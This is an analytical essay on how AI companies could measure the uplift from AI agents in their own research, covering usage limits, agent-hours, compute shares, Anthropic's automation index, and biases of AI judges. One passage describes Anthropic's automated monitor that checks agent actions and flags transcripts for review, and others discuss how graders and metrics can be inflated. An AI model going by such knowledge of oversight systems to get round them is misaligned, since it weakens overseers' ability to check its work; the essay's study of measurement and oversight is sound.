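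A company could also randomize usage limits, giving randomly chosen staff 100%, 50% or 25% of their usual AI allowance each week. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used the agents on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use them. But they treat this as an association, because people may use agents more in weeks when the work is easy. With random limits, the amount of AI available to each person wouldn't depend on how easy their work was that week. Companies also have a financial reason to learn how much AI helps, since Murphy-Hill and colleagues put the cost of AI usage at a large organization in the millions of dollars a year.

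Limiting people's AI use can understate uplift, because they give up their least valuable uses first. Suppose AI saves a researcher 20 hours a week, so that she does 60 hours' work in 40, an uplift of 1.5. The first half of her allowance saves 16 of those hours and the second half saves 4. If her allowance were halved, she would lose 4 hours, and simply doubling that figure would suggest that AI saves her 8 hours, an uplift of 1.2. Testing several limits would show how the hours saved change with the allowance, but most of the value lies near zero, where people object most. Staff could also get around a limit by using a personal account.

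Developers can measure the whole uplift directly only by comparing against a group that works without AI. Keeping a small group like this permanently would also show how the uplift changes as models improve. A group of ten people finishing five tasks a week for a quarter could reveal an uplift of about 1.4 or more, if the rest of the research staff were a large group and the tasks were comparable. That's enough to check a claimed uplift of 4, but not to tell 1.5 from 1.7.

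The group working without AI would become less representative every year, though. Volunteers for it aren't typical researchers, and people assigned to it would resent it. Everyone in the group would be working by hand in a codebase that agents had written, at a pace set by other people's tools, so their slowness would partly reflect how far the company had reorganized itself around AI. Rotating people through the group for two weeks at a time would spread the burden, but someone who hasn't programmed by hand for a year will be slow at first. Letting the group use an older model, frozen for a year, avoids most of these problems but gives up the comparison with no AI at all.

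Staggered access is the easiest of these designs to write into law. A company already has to decide who gets a new model first, and an auditor can check a random draw far more easily than an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

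## Counting agents, agent-hours and computing power

A company can count its running agents without a control group. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the same number and adds that Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions from that month.

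Together, the two figures imply a modest pace for each agent. If 30,000 agents ran day and night through August, they ran for a total of 22.3 million hours, and a billion decisions works out to about 45 per agent per hour, or one every 80 seconds. An agent editing files can act several times a minute, so many of the 30,000 may have been waiting for tests or training runs to finish. If Anthropic analysed only some of the decisions, the pace was faster.

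### OpenAI's "research intern"

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, so a system that finished one in five three-day tasks, with help, could arguably qualify.

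OpenAI relied on its own measurements, and it published several of them:

- By mid-August its research organization was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked.
- The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 a day of inference, the computing needed to run a model rather than train it. The researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Both figures use the prices OpenAI charges its customers.
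- The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot over that time.
- Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team stopped holding office hours.

OpenAI counts anyone in its research organization as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure. The top tenth use more than ten times as much inference as the median researcher, so the average of 3.1 probably describes few people well. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the 3.1 as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. Even that interpretation is generous, because the 3.1 measures running time, and an agent can run for hours without getting anything done.

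OpenAI's ratio is also hard to compare with Anthropic's figure. Thirty thousand agents running around the clock put in 90,000 eight-hour workdays every day. At OpenAI's ratio, that would imply a research staff of about 29,000, many times what Anthropic has. Anthropic may use agents far more heavily, or the two companies may define a running agent differently.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group involved at least one human intervention, so agents finished fewer than half of all tasks in that group without help. If they succeeded at 80% of them, for example, they finished fewer than 40% alone.

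In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates from OpenAI's chart that agents succeed alone 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person roughly 15 minutes, and he found little difference between July and the seven months as a whole. On tasks shorter than that, agents succeeded without help 86% of the time. METR's coding tests gave a longer task length at the 80% success rate, three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and Naam extrapolates about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

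Naam admits that his comparison is inexact. Test tasks come with full instructions and clear scoring, whereas a researcher's request may be two vague sentences that she clarifies later. An intervention also doesn't prove that the agent would have failed without it, since people who are watching tend to step in early. On the other hand, researchers presumably give agents the jobs they expect to go well, which raises the success rates. Naam's 15 minutes is too uncertain to measure what the models can do, but it is good evidence that people were still steering much of the work in those 3.1 agent-workdays.

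### What an agent-hour measures

An agent-hour is one agent running for one hour, and OpenAI's agent-workday is eight of those. The unit copies the person-hour, which works tolerably well because people work at roughly similar speeds and nobody can be in ten places at once. Agents have neither limitation, so several things can change the number of agent-hours without changing the result:

- **Splitting a job.** If 100 agents divide a 100-hour job perfectly, the number of agents rises a hundredfold and the total stays at 100 agent-hours. But each agent first has to read the same code and instructions. If that takes half an hour, the split adds about 50 agent-hours.
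- **Speed.** A model that writes half as fast, perhaps because its chips are overloaded, needs twice as many hours. A faster model brings the count down.
- **Failure.** Runs that produce nothing count as much as runs that succeed.
- **Idling.** One member of METR's staff sometimes fed an agent the same instructions in an endless loop. METR notes that this can inflate the number of active agents when an agent keeps running without doing real work.

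Suppose two teams at the same company both need a rule for deciding when two documents are near-copies. Team A gives the job to one agent running a fast model. Team B splits it among ten agents running a model half as fast, and forgets to switch one of them off.

| Agent-hours spent on | Team A (1 agent) | Team B (10 agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the existing code | 1 | 20 |
| Writing and testing the rule | 6 | 12 |
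| Waiting for a test run to finish | 3 | 30 |
| Looping after the job was done | 0 | 38 |
| Total | 10 | 100 |

Both teams merged the same code, but Team B used ten times as many agent-hours. The forgotten agent alone ran for 38 hours over the weekend before it hit a spending limit. If Team A now switched to a model twice as fast, its total would fall from 10 agent-hours to 6.5. A company full of such teams would report a 35% drop in AI activity even though its agents had improved.

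The extra agents did save Team B time. Its code was ready after a little over six hours, compared with ten for Team A. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents mostly help in this way, by getting through many problems faster, and that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as more agents join.

OpenAI announced in September that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematics problem in a few days, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*. If they ran continuously for three days, that is 720,000 agent-hours, the same as Anthropic's 30,000 agents run in a day. A company that used those hours on a single proof would report the same figure as one that used them on routine bug fixes.

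Agent-hours are more useful when a company also publishes what they produced. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 test in which nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended AI safety problem. They used 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing, and closed 97% of the performance gap they were asked to close. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. If those two worked 40 hours each, the agents worked ten hours for every human hour and closed about four times as much of the gap. Neither ratio can reliably convert agent-hours into human hours, but the hours, cost, result and human comparison together at least let readers see what happened.

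### Converting agents' work into human hours

The usual fix is to estimate how long a skilled person would have needed to produce the work that people accepted, regardless of how long the agents ran. Teams A and B built the same rule, so they would get the same score, perhaps 30 hours each. The duplicated reading and the weekend loop would not count.

METR used this method to estimate how much time its staff saved with Claude Code. In February 2026, Amy Deng applied it to 5,305 session transcripts that seven staff members had produced in January. GPT-4o first summarized what the agent did in each session but kept the code changes. GPT-5 then read each summary, excluded failed requests, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents, and estimated how long the rest would have taken an experienced engineer who knew the project.

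Deng measured people's own time by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. A window counted once even if someone was talking to five agents in it. The result for each day is

time savings factor = estimated hours without AI ÷ hours people spent working with AI

Someone who was active in 12 windows spent two hours. If GPT-5 valued the accepted work at eight hours, the factor is 4.

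The factors for the seven staff ranged from about 2 to almost 12. Allowing for day-to-day variation widens the range to the 1.5 to 13 that METR reported. The last column of this table is the product of METR's averages, which gives a rough total for the month.

| Staff member | Agents running at once, on average | Hours a day with Claude Code | Time savings factor | Implied human hours in January |
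|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.74 | 11.3 | 11.6 | 3,420 |
| B | 1.57 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 490 |
| C | 1.48 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 350 |
| D | 1.25 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 85 |
| E | 1.29 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 200 |
| F | 1.38 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 200 |
| G | 1.07 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 30 |

Staff member A accounts for about 70% of the total. He often had more than ten sessions open and let agents run alone for hours on detailed plans. A company's published total of human-equivalent hours could therefore come mostly from a handful of people like him, and any error in their estimates would carry over almost fully into that total.

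Deng calls the factors a "soft upper bound" on uplift, and there are several reasons to agree. One person checked eight of their own code changes and judged that about three and a half of them, accounting for 47% of the estimated hours, wouldn't have existed without AI. The staff were also specialists in their own work, so they would have finished it faster than the generic engineer whose hours GPT-5 estimated. The factors also leave out meetings and everything else the staff did without Claude Code.

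GPT-5 also tended to overestimate. Deng compared its estimates with 34 human ones, and on average they were within a factor of two to three, usually higher. When several staff estimated their own time savings for a few days, every answer was below the calculated one, which is surprising because people often overestimate how much AI helps them. The largest time-savings factor Deng found was 196, for a session in which the user typed two messages and the agent evaluated 23 software tools. GPT-5 estimated that this would take a human 13 hours, which may be right, but few people would spend 13 hours on it.

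Epoch AI adapted the method to code that anyone can inspect. It looked at 41 core contributors to the public codebase of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how many hours each merged change would have taken without AI assistance. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of the contributors' working days produced code estimated to need at least 24 hours of unassisted work. The share was 2.0% a year earlier, but that represents only two of 101 days. The last quarter of 2025, when the share was 1.0% of 578 days, is a more reliable baseline for measuring the rise.

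The three models ranked the changes in almost the same order, but for a typical change the highest estimate of hours was 2.5 times the lowest. If the estimates are 2.5 times too high, a "24-hour" day contains less than ten hours of work, which plenty of engineers manage without AI. The trend is more believable than the number of hours, provided that the same models are used to estimate every year's work. A company that reported human-equivalent hours would have to say which model it used, and redo the estimates for its old work whenever it switched to a new one.

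### Money and computing power

Companies could also report what they spend on inference for agents, but that figure changes with prices. If OpenAI halved its prices, its median researcher's spending would fall from $600 a day to $300 for the same work. A researcher who moved to a more expensive model would seem to be using more AI even if she gave it fewer tasks.

The share of research computing power that goes to running agents, rather than training and testing models, avoids the price problem. Inflating it would also hurt the company, because useless agents would take chips away from training runs. An individual engineer doesn't face that tradeoff. If her manager sets a target for AI use, as TechSpot reported that Meta had done for engineering teams, she can easily meet it by leaving an agent in a loop all weekend.

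The share of computing power spent on agents depends on how a company defines its categories. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from the results, so much of the computing goes on running agents. Two companies doing identical work could report very different shares if one counted this as training and the other as agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements, including the allocation of computing power, and the company put its safety work at about 6% of research computing in one July week. As Raj notes, Anthropic itself warned that safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing many chips. The same is true of choosing what to work on, so a measure based on chips will miss much of the thinking.

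Chan and colleagues also proposed tracking computing as a share of all research spending, because a company that replaces researchers with agents would spend less on salaries and more on machines. But the share can also change while everyone's job stays the same. Suppose a company pays its researchers $100 million a year and rents chips for $400 million, so computing is 80% of the total. If chip rents halve, the share falls to 67%. If rents stay the same and the company buys $1.2 billion of chips that will last four years, the share rises to 94% if the company counts the whole purchase at once, or 88% if it spreads the cost. The company would need to publish its staff numbers and amount of computing power alongside the percentage so that readers could remove the effect of prices and purchases.

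Figures for computing power are still harder to fake than a staff survey or a count of agents. Chips have serial numbers, their electricity use shows up on bills, cloud providers keep their own copies of invoices, and accountants already check the spending. Shares of computing power must also add up to 100%, so a company can't inflate one category without shrinking another.

A total can hide large changes in how computing power is used, however. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, to more secure research environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. Researchers moved other work onto the free chips, and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.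 Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

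## Anthropic's index: rating thousands of research tasks by who leads them

Agent-hours and chips measure what a company puts into its research but don't show who led the work. The Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic published on 17 September 2026, tries to show this by rating how much of the company's AI research work the Claude models do. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, and Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

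Anthropic published the index alongside figures on how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. It expects all of these figures to change if AI companies agree to slow down.

### The six levels

Each task gets an Automation Level from AL0 to AL5, a scale that Epoch AI proposed in June 2026 along with its list of research tasks. The last column of this table shows what building the near-copy filter would look like at each level.

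| Level | Name | What AI does | The filter at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Nothing | A researcher writes the filter by hand |
| AL1 | Marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing, without changing how the work gets done | She asks a model which library compares texts fastest |
| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | An editor completes her lines and she reads each one |
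| AL3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | She has an agent write the matching rule, then the data loader, then the tests, and fits them together |
| AL4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | She asks for a filter, tells the agent halfway through that it is deleting too many proofs, and approves the result |
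| AL5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | An agent builds the filter and puts it to use, and she reads about it in a log |

The difference between AL3 and AL4 can be small in practice. A researcher who likes to monitor the agent closely might make three requests where her colleague makes one. Her task is then rated AL3 and his AL4, though the agent may have written the same code for both.

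AL5 is also open to interpretation. As Mint reports it, an AI system at AL5 would find a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement. Epoch AI's definition is looser. It allows "little" human involvement and applies to a single task that somebody else may have chosen. A company that uses the stricter definition can more easily report that nothing has reached AL5.

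Claude's monitoring of agents at Anthropic is arguably already close to AL5 as Epoch AI words it, although Anthropic may not count it as research work. An automated monitor checks every action by the agents on Anthropic's main internal platform before it happens, and a separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. Only about 50 of those reach a person.

### From work records to 26%

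The most detailed press account of the method is *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 tasks involved in developing models. It grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. The 378 categories at the finest level hold about 40 tasks each on average.

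Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude assigned the levels. In the filter project, Claude might have to reconstruct who did what from a message from someone asking why maths scores had dropped, a document comparing sizes for the test models, and an agent's log of building the filter.

If Anthropic drew the 15,000 tasks at random, the sample is large enough that chance alone would move the 26% by less than one percentage point either way. The choice of records, the grader and the weights can each move it much further.

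It is harder to tell how Anthropic scored February. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic's chart goes back to August 2025, but the tasks come from July 2026. The most natural method would be to take July's list and look up how people did the same kinds of task in earlier months, much as statisticians price one fixed basket of goods in different years.

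With a fixed list, the index can't rise merely because the mix of work has changed. But the list leaves out any job that people did in February and no longer did in July, perhaps because AI had made it unnecessary. It also includes jobs that barely existed in February, such as planning a night's work for a dozen agents. And if staff kept poorer records of their AI use in February, the grader might have rated some tasks too low for that month, which would exaggerate the rise.

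### Claude grading Claude

Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Google has published guidance on the general problem. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AI judges can favor longer answers, give too much weight to grammar and formatting, and score the output of related models more highly.

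Those biases concern judgments of an answer's quality, but they could also affect Anthropic's grader, which decides who led a task. An agent that finishes a job often leaves a long, tidy report of everything it did. The only record of the researcher's contribution may be a Slack message telling the agent to try a smaller model, even if that message rescued the project. A grader biased toward length and polish would credit the agent.

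Using a separate Claude as grader helps less than it might seem to. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends discounting AI judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Two Claude models probably share many blind spots. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the two together are worth about 1.1 independent graders by the usual formula, 2 ÷ (1 + 0.8).

How the scale is presented to the grader could also change its answers. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave judge models an AI response that encouraged someone to give melatonin to a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the response broke a rule against regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given OpenAI's full rulebook, which contains the same rule. The judges they tested were almost always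 more lenient with the longer set of rules.

Deciding whether a response breaks a rule is different from choosing an Automation Level, so the leniency may not carry over. But it would be easy to check whether Claude puts the same tasks at AL4 when it sees all six definitions as when it sees only the AL4 definition. Liao and colleagues found that clearer rules and further training made judges more consistent, while prompting them to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help. If the two graders disagreed, Anthropic would do better to rewrite the definition than to ask Claude to reason more carefully.

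Anthropic has other evidence that Claude needs less help. In its June report, Anthropic said that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success only if Claude clearly finished the job without corrections. As with the index, a Claude judge made the ratings, so the success rate isn't an independent check on the index.

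These problems don't mean the rise from under 1% is an illusion. If the same Claude graded both months in the same way, a constant bias would inflate the February figure as well as the August one. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than the level, as with the AI estimates of the hours behind code changes.

People could check the level directly by regrading 300 randomly chosen tasks, using the original records rather than Claude's summary of them. This would estimate the share at AL4 to within about 5 percentage points and take one person a few weeks, at half an hour per task. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and they could do the regrading.

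### How much the border matters

More than 90% of the work is rated AL3 or above and 26% is rated AL4, so at least 64% must be at AL3. If the grader moved one in ten of those AL3 tasks up a level, the headline AL4 figure would rise by more than 6 points.

Honest mistakes in both directions don't cancel out, because there are many more AL3 tasks to promote than AL4 tasks to demote. If the true shares were 69% at AL3 and 21% at AL4, and the grader put a tenth of each group in the other, the AL4 share would lose 2.1 points and gain 6.9, for a reported share of about 26%.

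The February figure eases this worry a little. If a third of the work was at AL3 in February, the grader can have wrongly promoted at most 3% of that third, because any more would have pushed the February total above 1%. But graders make most of their mistakes on borderline tasks, and there were probably far more of those by August.

A rough model shows how sensitive the headline figure is. It assumes that AI's role in each task can be placed on a continuous scale, that the tasks follow a bell curve along that scale, and that the borders between levels are evenly spaced. Under these assumptions, the two August figures imply a standard deviation of about half a level.

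| Average level of the work, compared with August | Share at AL4 or above |
|---|---|
| 0.87 lower | 1% (about where February was) |
| 0.1 lower | 20% |
| The same | 26% |
| 0.1 higher | 33% |
| 0.87 higher | 85% |

A grader who was stricter or more generous by a tenth of a level would have reported 20% or 33% instead of 26%.

Under this model, the headline share can speed up or slow down even when the average level rises steadily. In February only the far tail of the curve had crossed the border, and by August the thick middle had begun to cross. If the average level rose by the same amount again in the next six months, the headline would go from 26% to 85%. A year later it would barely move, because little of the curve would be left to cross. Publishing the share at every level each time, as well as the share above one border, would let readers see this.

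The border also assumes that people make the decisions at AL3. In a randomized trial described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), professional analysts chose their agent's favored option 86% of the time, so some work at AL3 may be closer to AL4 than it appears in the records.

### Twenty-six percent of what?

An index like this is a weighted average. If AI leads a fraction a of the tasks in each category, and the category has weight w, then

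index = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

where the weights add up to 1. 凤凰网, Mint and Raj report the result without the weights. Anthropic's phrase is 26% of its AI research "work", which could mean tasks, hours or something else. By October the policy advocate Nathan Calvin had turned it into 26% of AI development "tasks" in a list of criticisms of the company, quoted by thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

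The choice can matter more than any error by the grader. At a hypothetical company, AI might lead 45% of coding tasks, 10% of tasks in running experiments, and none of the direction-setting.

| Kind of work | Tasks that AI leads | Weight by number of tasks | Weight by staff time | Weight by computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 45% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Running experiments | 10% | 30% | 30% | 70% |
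| Setting direction | 0% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Index | | 25.5% | 16.5% | 11.5% |

Direction-setting gets a fifth of the computing power here because teams run small pilot experiments to choose between ideas.

Counting tasks is the simplest method, but AI makes it easy to create more tasks. Suppose the company's sample has 200 tasks, and AI leads 45 of the 100 coding tasks, 6 of the 60 tasks in running experiments, and none of the other 40. The index is then 51 of 200, or 25.5%. Staff then start asking agents for dashboards and extra tests that nobody would have written by hand, which adds 100 coding tasks, all led by AI. The index rises to 151 of 300, or about 50%, although people do the same work as before.

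Missing records can have a similar effect. People often decide a project's direction in a meeting or over lunch, while agents log everything. If half of the 40 direction-setting tasks went unrecorded, the sample would shrink to 180 and the index would rise to 28%.

Weighting tasks by staff time seems better, since it reflects what people do. Anthropic's June report describes a possible future in which people spend most of their time setting direction, a "single-digit fraction" of the work. Direction-setting would then dominate an index weighted by hours but hardly affect one weighted by number of tasks.

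But if the weights come from current staff time, work that AI takes over completely gets a weight of zero, because people no longer spend hours on it. If AI led all of the coding in the example and staff split their time 40/60 between experiments and direction, the index would drop from 16.5% to 4%, although far more of the research would be automated. The old weights of 30/30/40 would give 33%, which better reflects the increase in automation. So a company that weights by time should use the hours from a fixed earlier period, or estimate how long each task would have taken without AI.

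### Breaking the total down

The invented company's single index also doesn't show that AI leads almost half of the coding and none of the direction-setting. Another company could get the same 25.5% by having AI lead about a quarter of every kind of work, including the choice of what to research. That company would be much closer to having models that develop their own successors.

Team totals would help for a similar reason. A team that builds training infrastructure may use Claude very differently from one that studies new training methods. If the index rises because the infrastructure team switched to a new agent, the rise is weak evidence that AI is getting better at research. Anthropic could build this breakdown from its 378 fine categories, though it might not want competitors to see which parts of its research go fastest. It could publish the broad groups and let outside evaluators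 see the rest.

The split between safety work and capabilities work matters most to outsiders. Suppose 10% of a company's research tasks concern safety and the rest concern capabilities. If AI leads 5% of the safety tasks and 28.3% of the capabilities tasks, the total is 26%, the same as if it led 26% of both. In the first case, AI is helping to make models more powerful much more than it is helping to make them safe, but nobody could tell from the total. Even raising the safety figure from 5% to 26% would add only about 2 points to the total.

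Anthropic has instead published the share of its AI research computing power that went to safety work. From 13 to 20 July 2026, this was about 6% for all AI research and about 12% for AI-driven AI research.

If the AI-driven research is part of the total, it can't have used more than about half of the computing power, because 12% of half is 6% of the whole. If it used a quarter, AI-driven safety work took 3% of the total, and the remaining safety work took 4% of the other three quarters. So safety got a larger share of the computing power in AI-driven research than in the rest. One possible reason is that large training runs, which need enormous numbers of chips, mostly fall outside AI-driven research.

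Anthropic considers both percentages conservative, according to 凤凰网. It left out work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the computing power it uses for safety classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous requests and answers.

These are fair points, but there are also reasons for caution in the other direction. One week is a short sample, and Anthropic chose which projects counted as safety. The share also depends on what else the company is running. If a new training run had increased its research computing by half that week, the same safety work would have been 4% of the total instead of 6%. The share of research staff working mainly on safety would be a useful companion figure, since it doesn't depend on the timing of training runs.

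### A list of tasks that every company could use

Anthropic has suggested that other AI companies regularly publish comparable measurements, and it acknowledges that there is no standard method for making them. It borrowed Epoch AI's scale but drew its 542 categories from its own records, so another company that did the same would get different categories.

That alone could make similar companies look different. Suppose two companies do identical research and give each category equal weight. At both, AI leads half of the coding categories and none of the direction-setting ones. One company lists 20 kinds of coding and 5 kinds of direction-setting, and reports 10 ÷ 25 = 40%. The other lists 10 kinds of coding and 15 kinds of direction-setting, and reports 5 ÷ 25 = 20%.

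Epoch AI's list of more than sixty tasks is meant as a common starting point. Its six categories follow the research cycle, and each has defined inputs and outputs. In the "Run" category, for example, the inputs might be a benchmark and the software it needs, and the output a set of final results. This category includes monitoring training runs and fixing them when they fail, maintaining large clusters of chips, and keeping models running reliably for users.

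Epoch AI decided against organizing the list by stage of training because jobs such as writing experiment code would have appeared several times. It split a task whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. It also listed tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, in more detail because people disagree most about those. The extra detail should make the list less crude, but it gives those tasks more influence in any index that simply counts entries.

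Companies could also use the list to survey researchers about their uplift on each task, or to sort records of AI use by task. If they referred to the same tasks in the documents they publish with new models, a claim about "running experiments" would mean the same thing at each company.

Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective" and has asked researchers for corrections. It also warns that future AI systems may not do research the way people do. For example, human researchers write memos to tell colleagues what they found, but agents might share results some other way, and "write a memo" would then be a poor task to track. A fixed list of tasks would gradually become outdated, but changing it every year would make the years hard to compare. Whenever Epoch AI revised the list, companies could score both the old and new versions for one period so that readers could connect the two series.

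Even with the same list, companies would need to agree on the weights, the grader and the records. As a good compromise, each could keep its own detailed categories, map them onto Epoch AI's tasks, and use one published set of weights. Outside evaluators could then grade a few hundred tasks from each company. Campbell reports that Anthropic believes other labs could reproduce its index if third parties validated the results.

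The figures other companies released that autumn don't fit this format. OpenAI compared agents' running time with human workdays, and Google gave no percentage for research. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised on 5 November that the company would report on the speed of its AI progress "in the coming weeks". If that report updates the index, the most useful additions would be the weights and the August score recalculated under any new method.

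## Who gets credit for ideas, experiment designs and research decisions

Software records who wrote each line of code, but an idea may leave no trace in the finished work. Suppose a researcher on the filter project asks a model on Monday why maths scores have dropped. Halfway down a long reply, the model mentions that the training data may contain repeated documents, and she skims past it. On Thursday she proposes a filter for near-copies at a team meeting and believes the idea is her own. The company can check which lines of the filter an agent wrote, but there is no record of Monday's chat in the code or the minutes.

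Ideas are also harder to value than code, because a single idea can matter more than thousands of lines. Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training, started as an entry in a public contest to train a small model quickly. According to METR (2026), developers later used it to train the far larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Muon would still count for less than a folder of plotting scripts if credit were measured in lines of code.

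### Could Claude have picked a better next step?

Anthropic has tested how well Claude chooses the next step in a research session. It took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher's next step took the session off course for a while. Several Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the step from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. In April 2026, it preferred Mythos Preview's step 64% of the time.

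With 129 moments, chance could move either percentage by about 8 points, so the rise is probably real but its size is uncertain. The choice of moments matters more, because the researcher had gone wrong in all of them and a model could often win just by suggesting something else. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, and says in a footnote that the models won only about 20% of the time at another 127 moments, where the researcher had made a strong move.

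If a fifth of a researcher's choices are detours and the rest are strong moves, Mythos Preview would win about 29% of the time (0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20%), assuming the 20% applies to it. It would win more than half the time only if over two thirds of her choices were detours. The Next Web reported that Claude "matched the human's judgment 51% of the time" without mentioning how Anthropic had picked the moments, so a reader would reasonably conclude that Claude was as good as the researchers.

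The judge also knew how the researcher's step turned out, but nobody tried the step the model suggested. This helps the model when the researcher's step failed and hurts it when that step worked. The researchers never saw the model's suggestions, so the test measures what Claude could have contributed rather than what it did.

Another Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and credit each one to Claude or the user. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The sessions came from Claude Code users in general, so the split may be different for AI researchers.

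The method could work inside an AI company, but a single combined share would be misleading. If a user makes 7 of a session's 10 planning decisions and 8 of its 40 execution decisions, her combined share is 30%, even though she chose most of what to build. The classifier also reads only the session, so if she got her plan from a chatbot the day before, the plan counts as hers.

### What agents have added to a public contest

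Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to reach a fixed level of accuracy on eight chips in the shortest time. Each new record comes with its code and a description. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

METR classified all 77 records on two scales, with help from Claude Code. The first rated the idea's depth as shallow (changing a setting), moderate, deep or breakthrough (new research that others adopt widely). The second recorded whether contributors had invented the idea for the contest, adapted it or imported it unchanged.

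Four records credit an AI agent, each alongside a human. METR rated the ideas in all four as shallow or moderate in depth, and none was new. But it cautions that recent human records look much the same, so four examples can't establish that agents have shallower ideas. Depth can also be a poor guide to usefulness. In one of the four records, an agent called Station found that compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

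The records don't show how much humans steered these agents, how much computing the agents used, or how many attempts failed. Failures are a large part of the work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people took roughly 16 hours to achieve a 1% speedup, mostly spent on ideas that didn't work. METR (2026) says that, in general, reports of AI contributions to such problems favor successes. The classification is one person's judgment, published in METR's *Notes*, a series that METR labels rough and unpolished.

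Agents have since tried far more ideas than any person could. The company Prime Intellect let two of them work for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. According to its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), they made about 10,000 runs and reached 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. Its later leaderboard lists a human record of 2,600 steps and a best model result of 2,726. People had chosen the target and limited what the agents could change. With that many tries, an agent may also find a better setting without having any idea that a researcher would call good.

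How much that matters depends on how much progress comes from good ideas. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The speedrun partly supports this. Shallow and moderate records together made training about 21 times faster, while deep records and breakthroughs together added a factor of only about 1.5. But the contest measures only its own training times, so it leaves out Muon's use in other models and undervalues ideas that spread.

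### Research with and without a score

In two experiments from the summer of 2026, agents worked on whole research problems, with opposite results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for chips. Those researchers then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers would, scoring it 2 out of 6 on one question and 1 on the other, both clear rejections.

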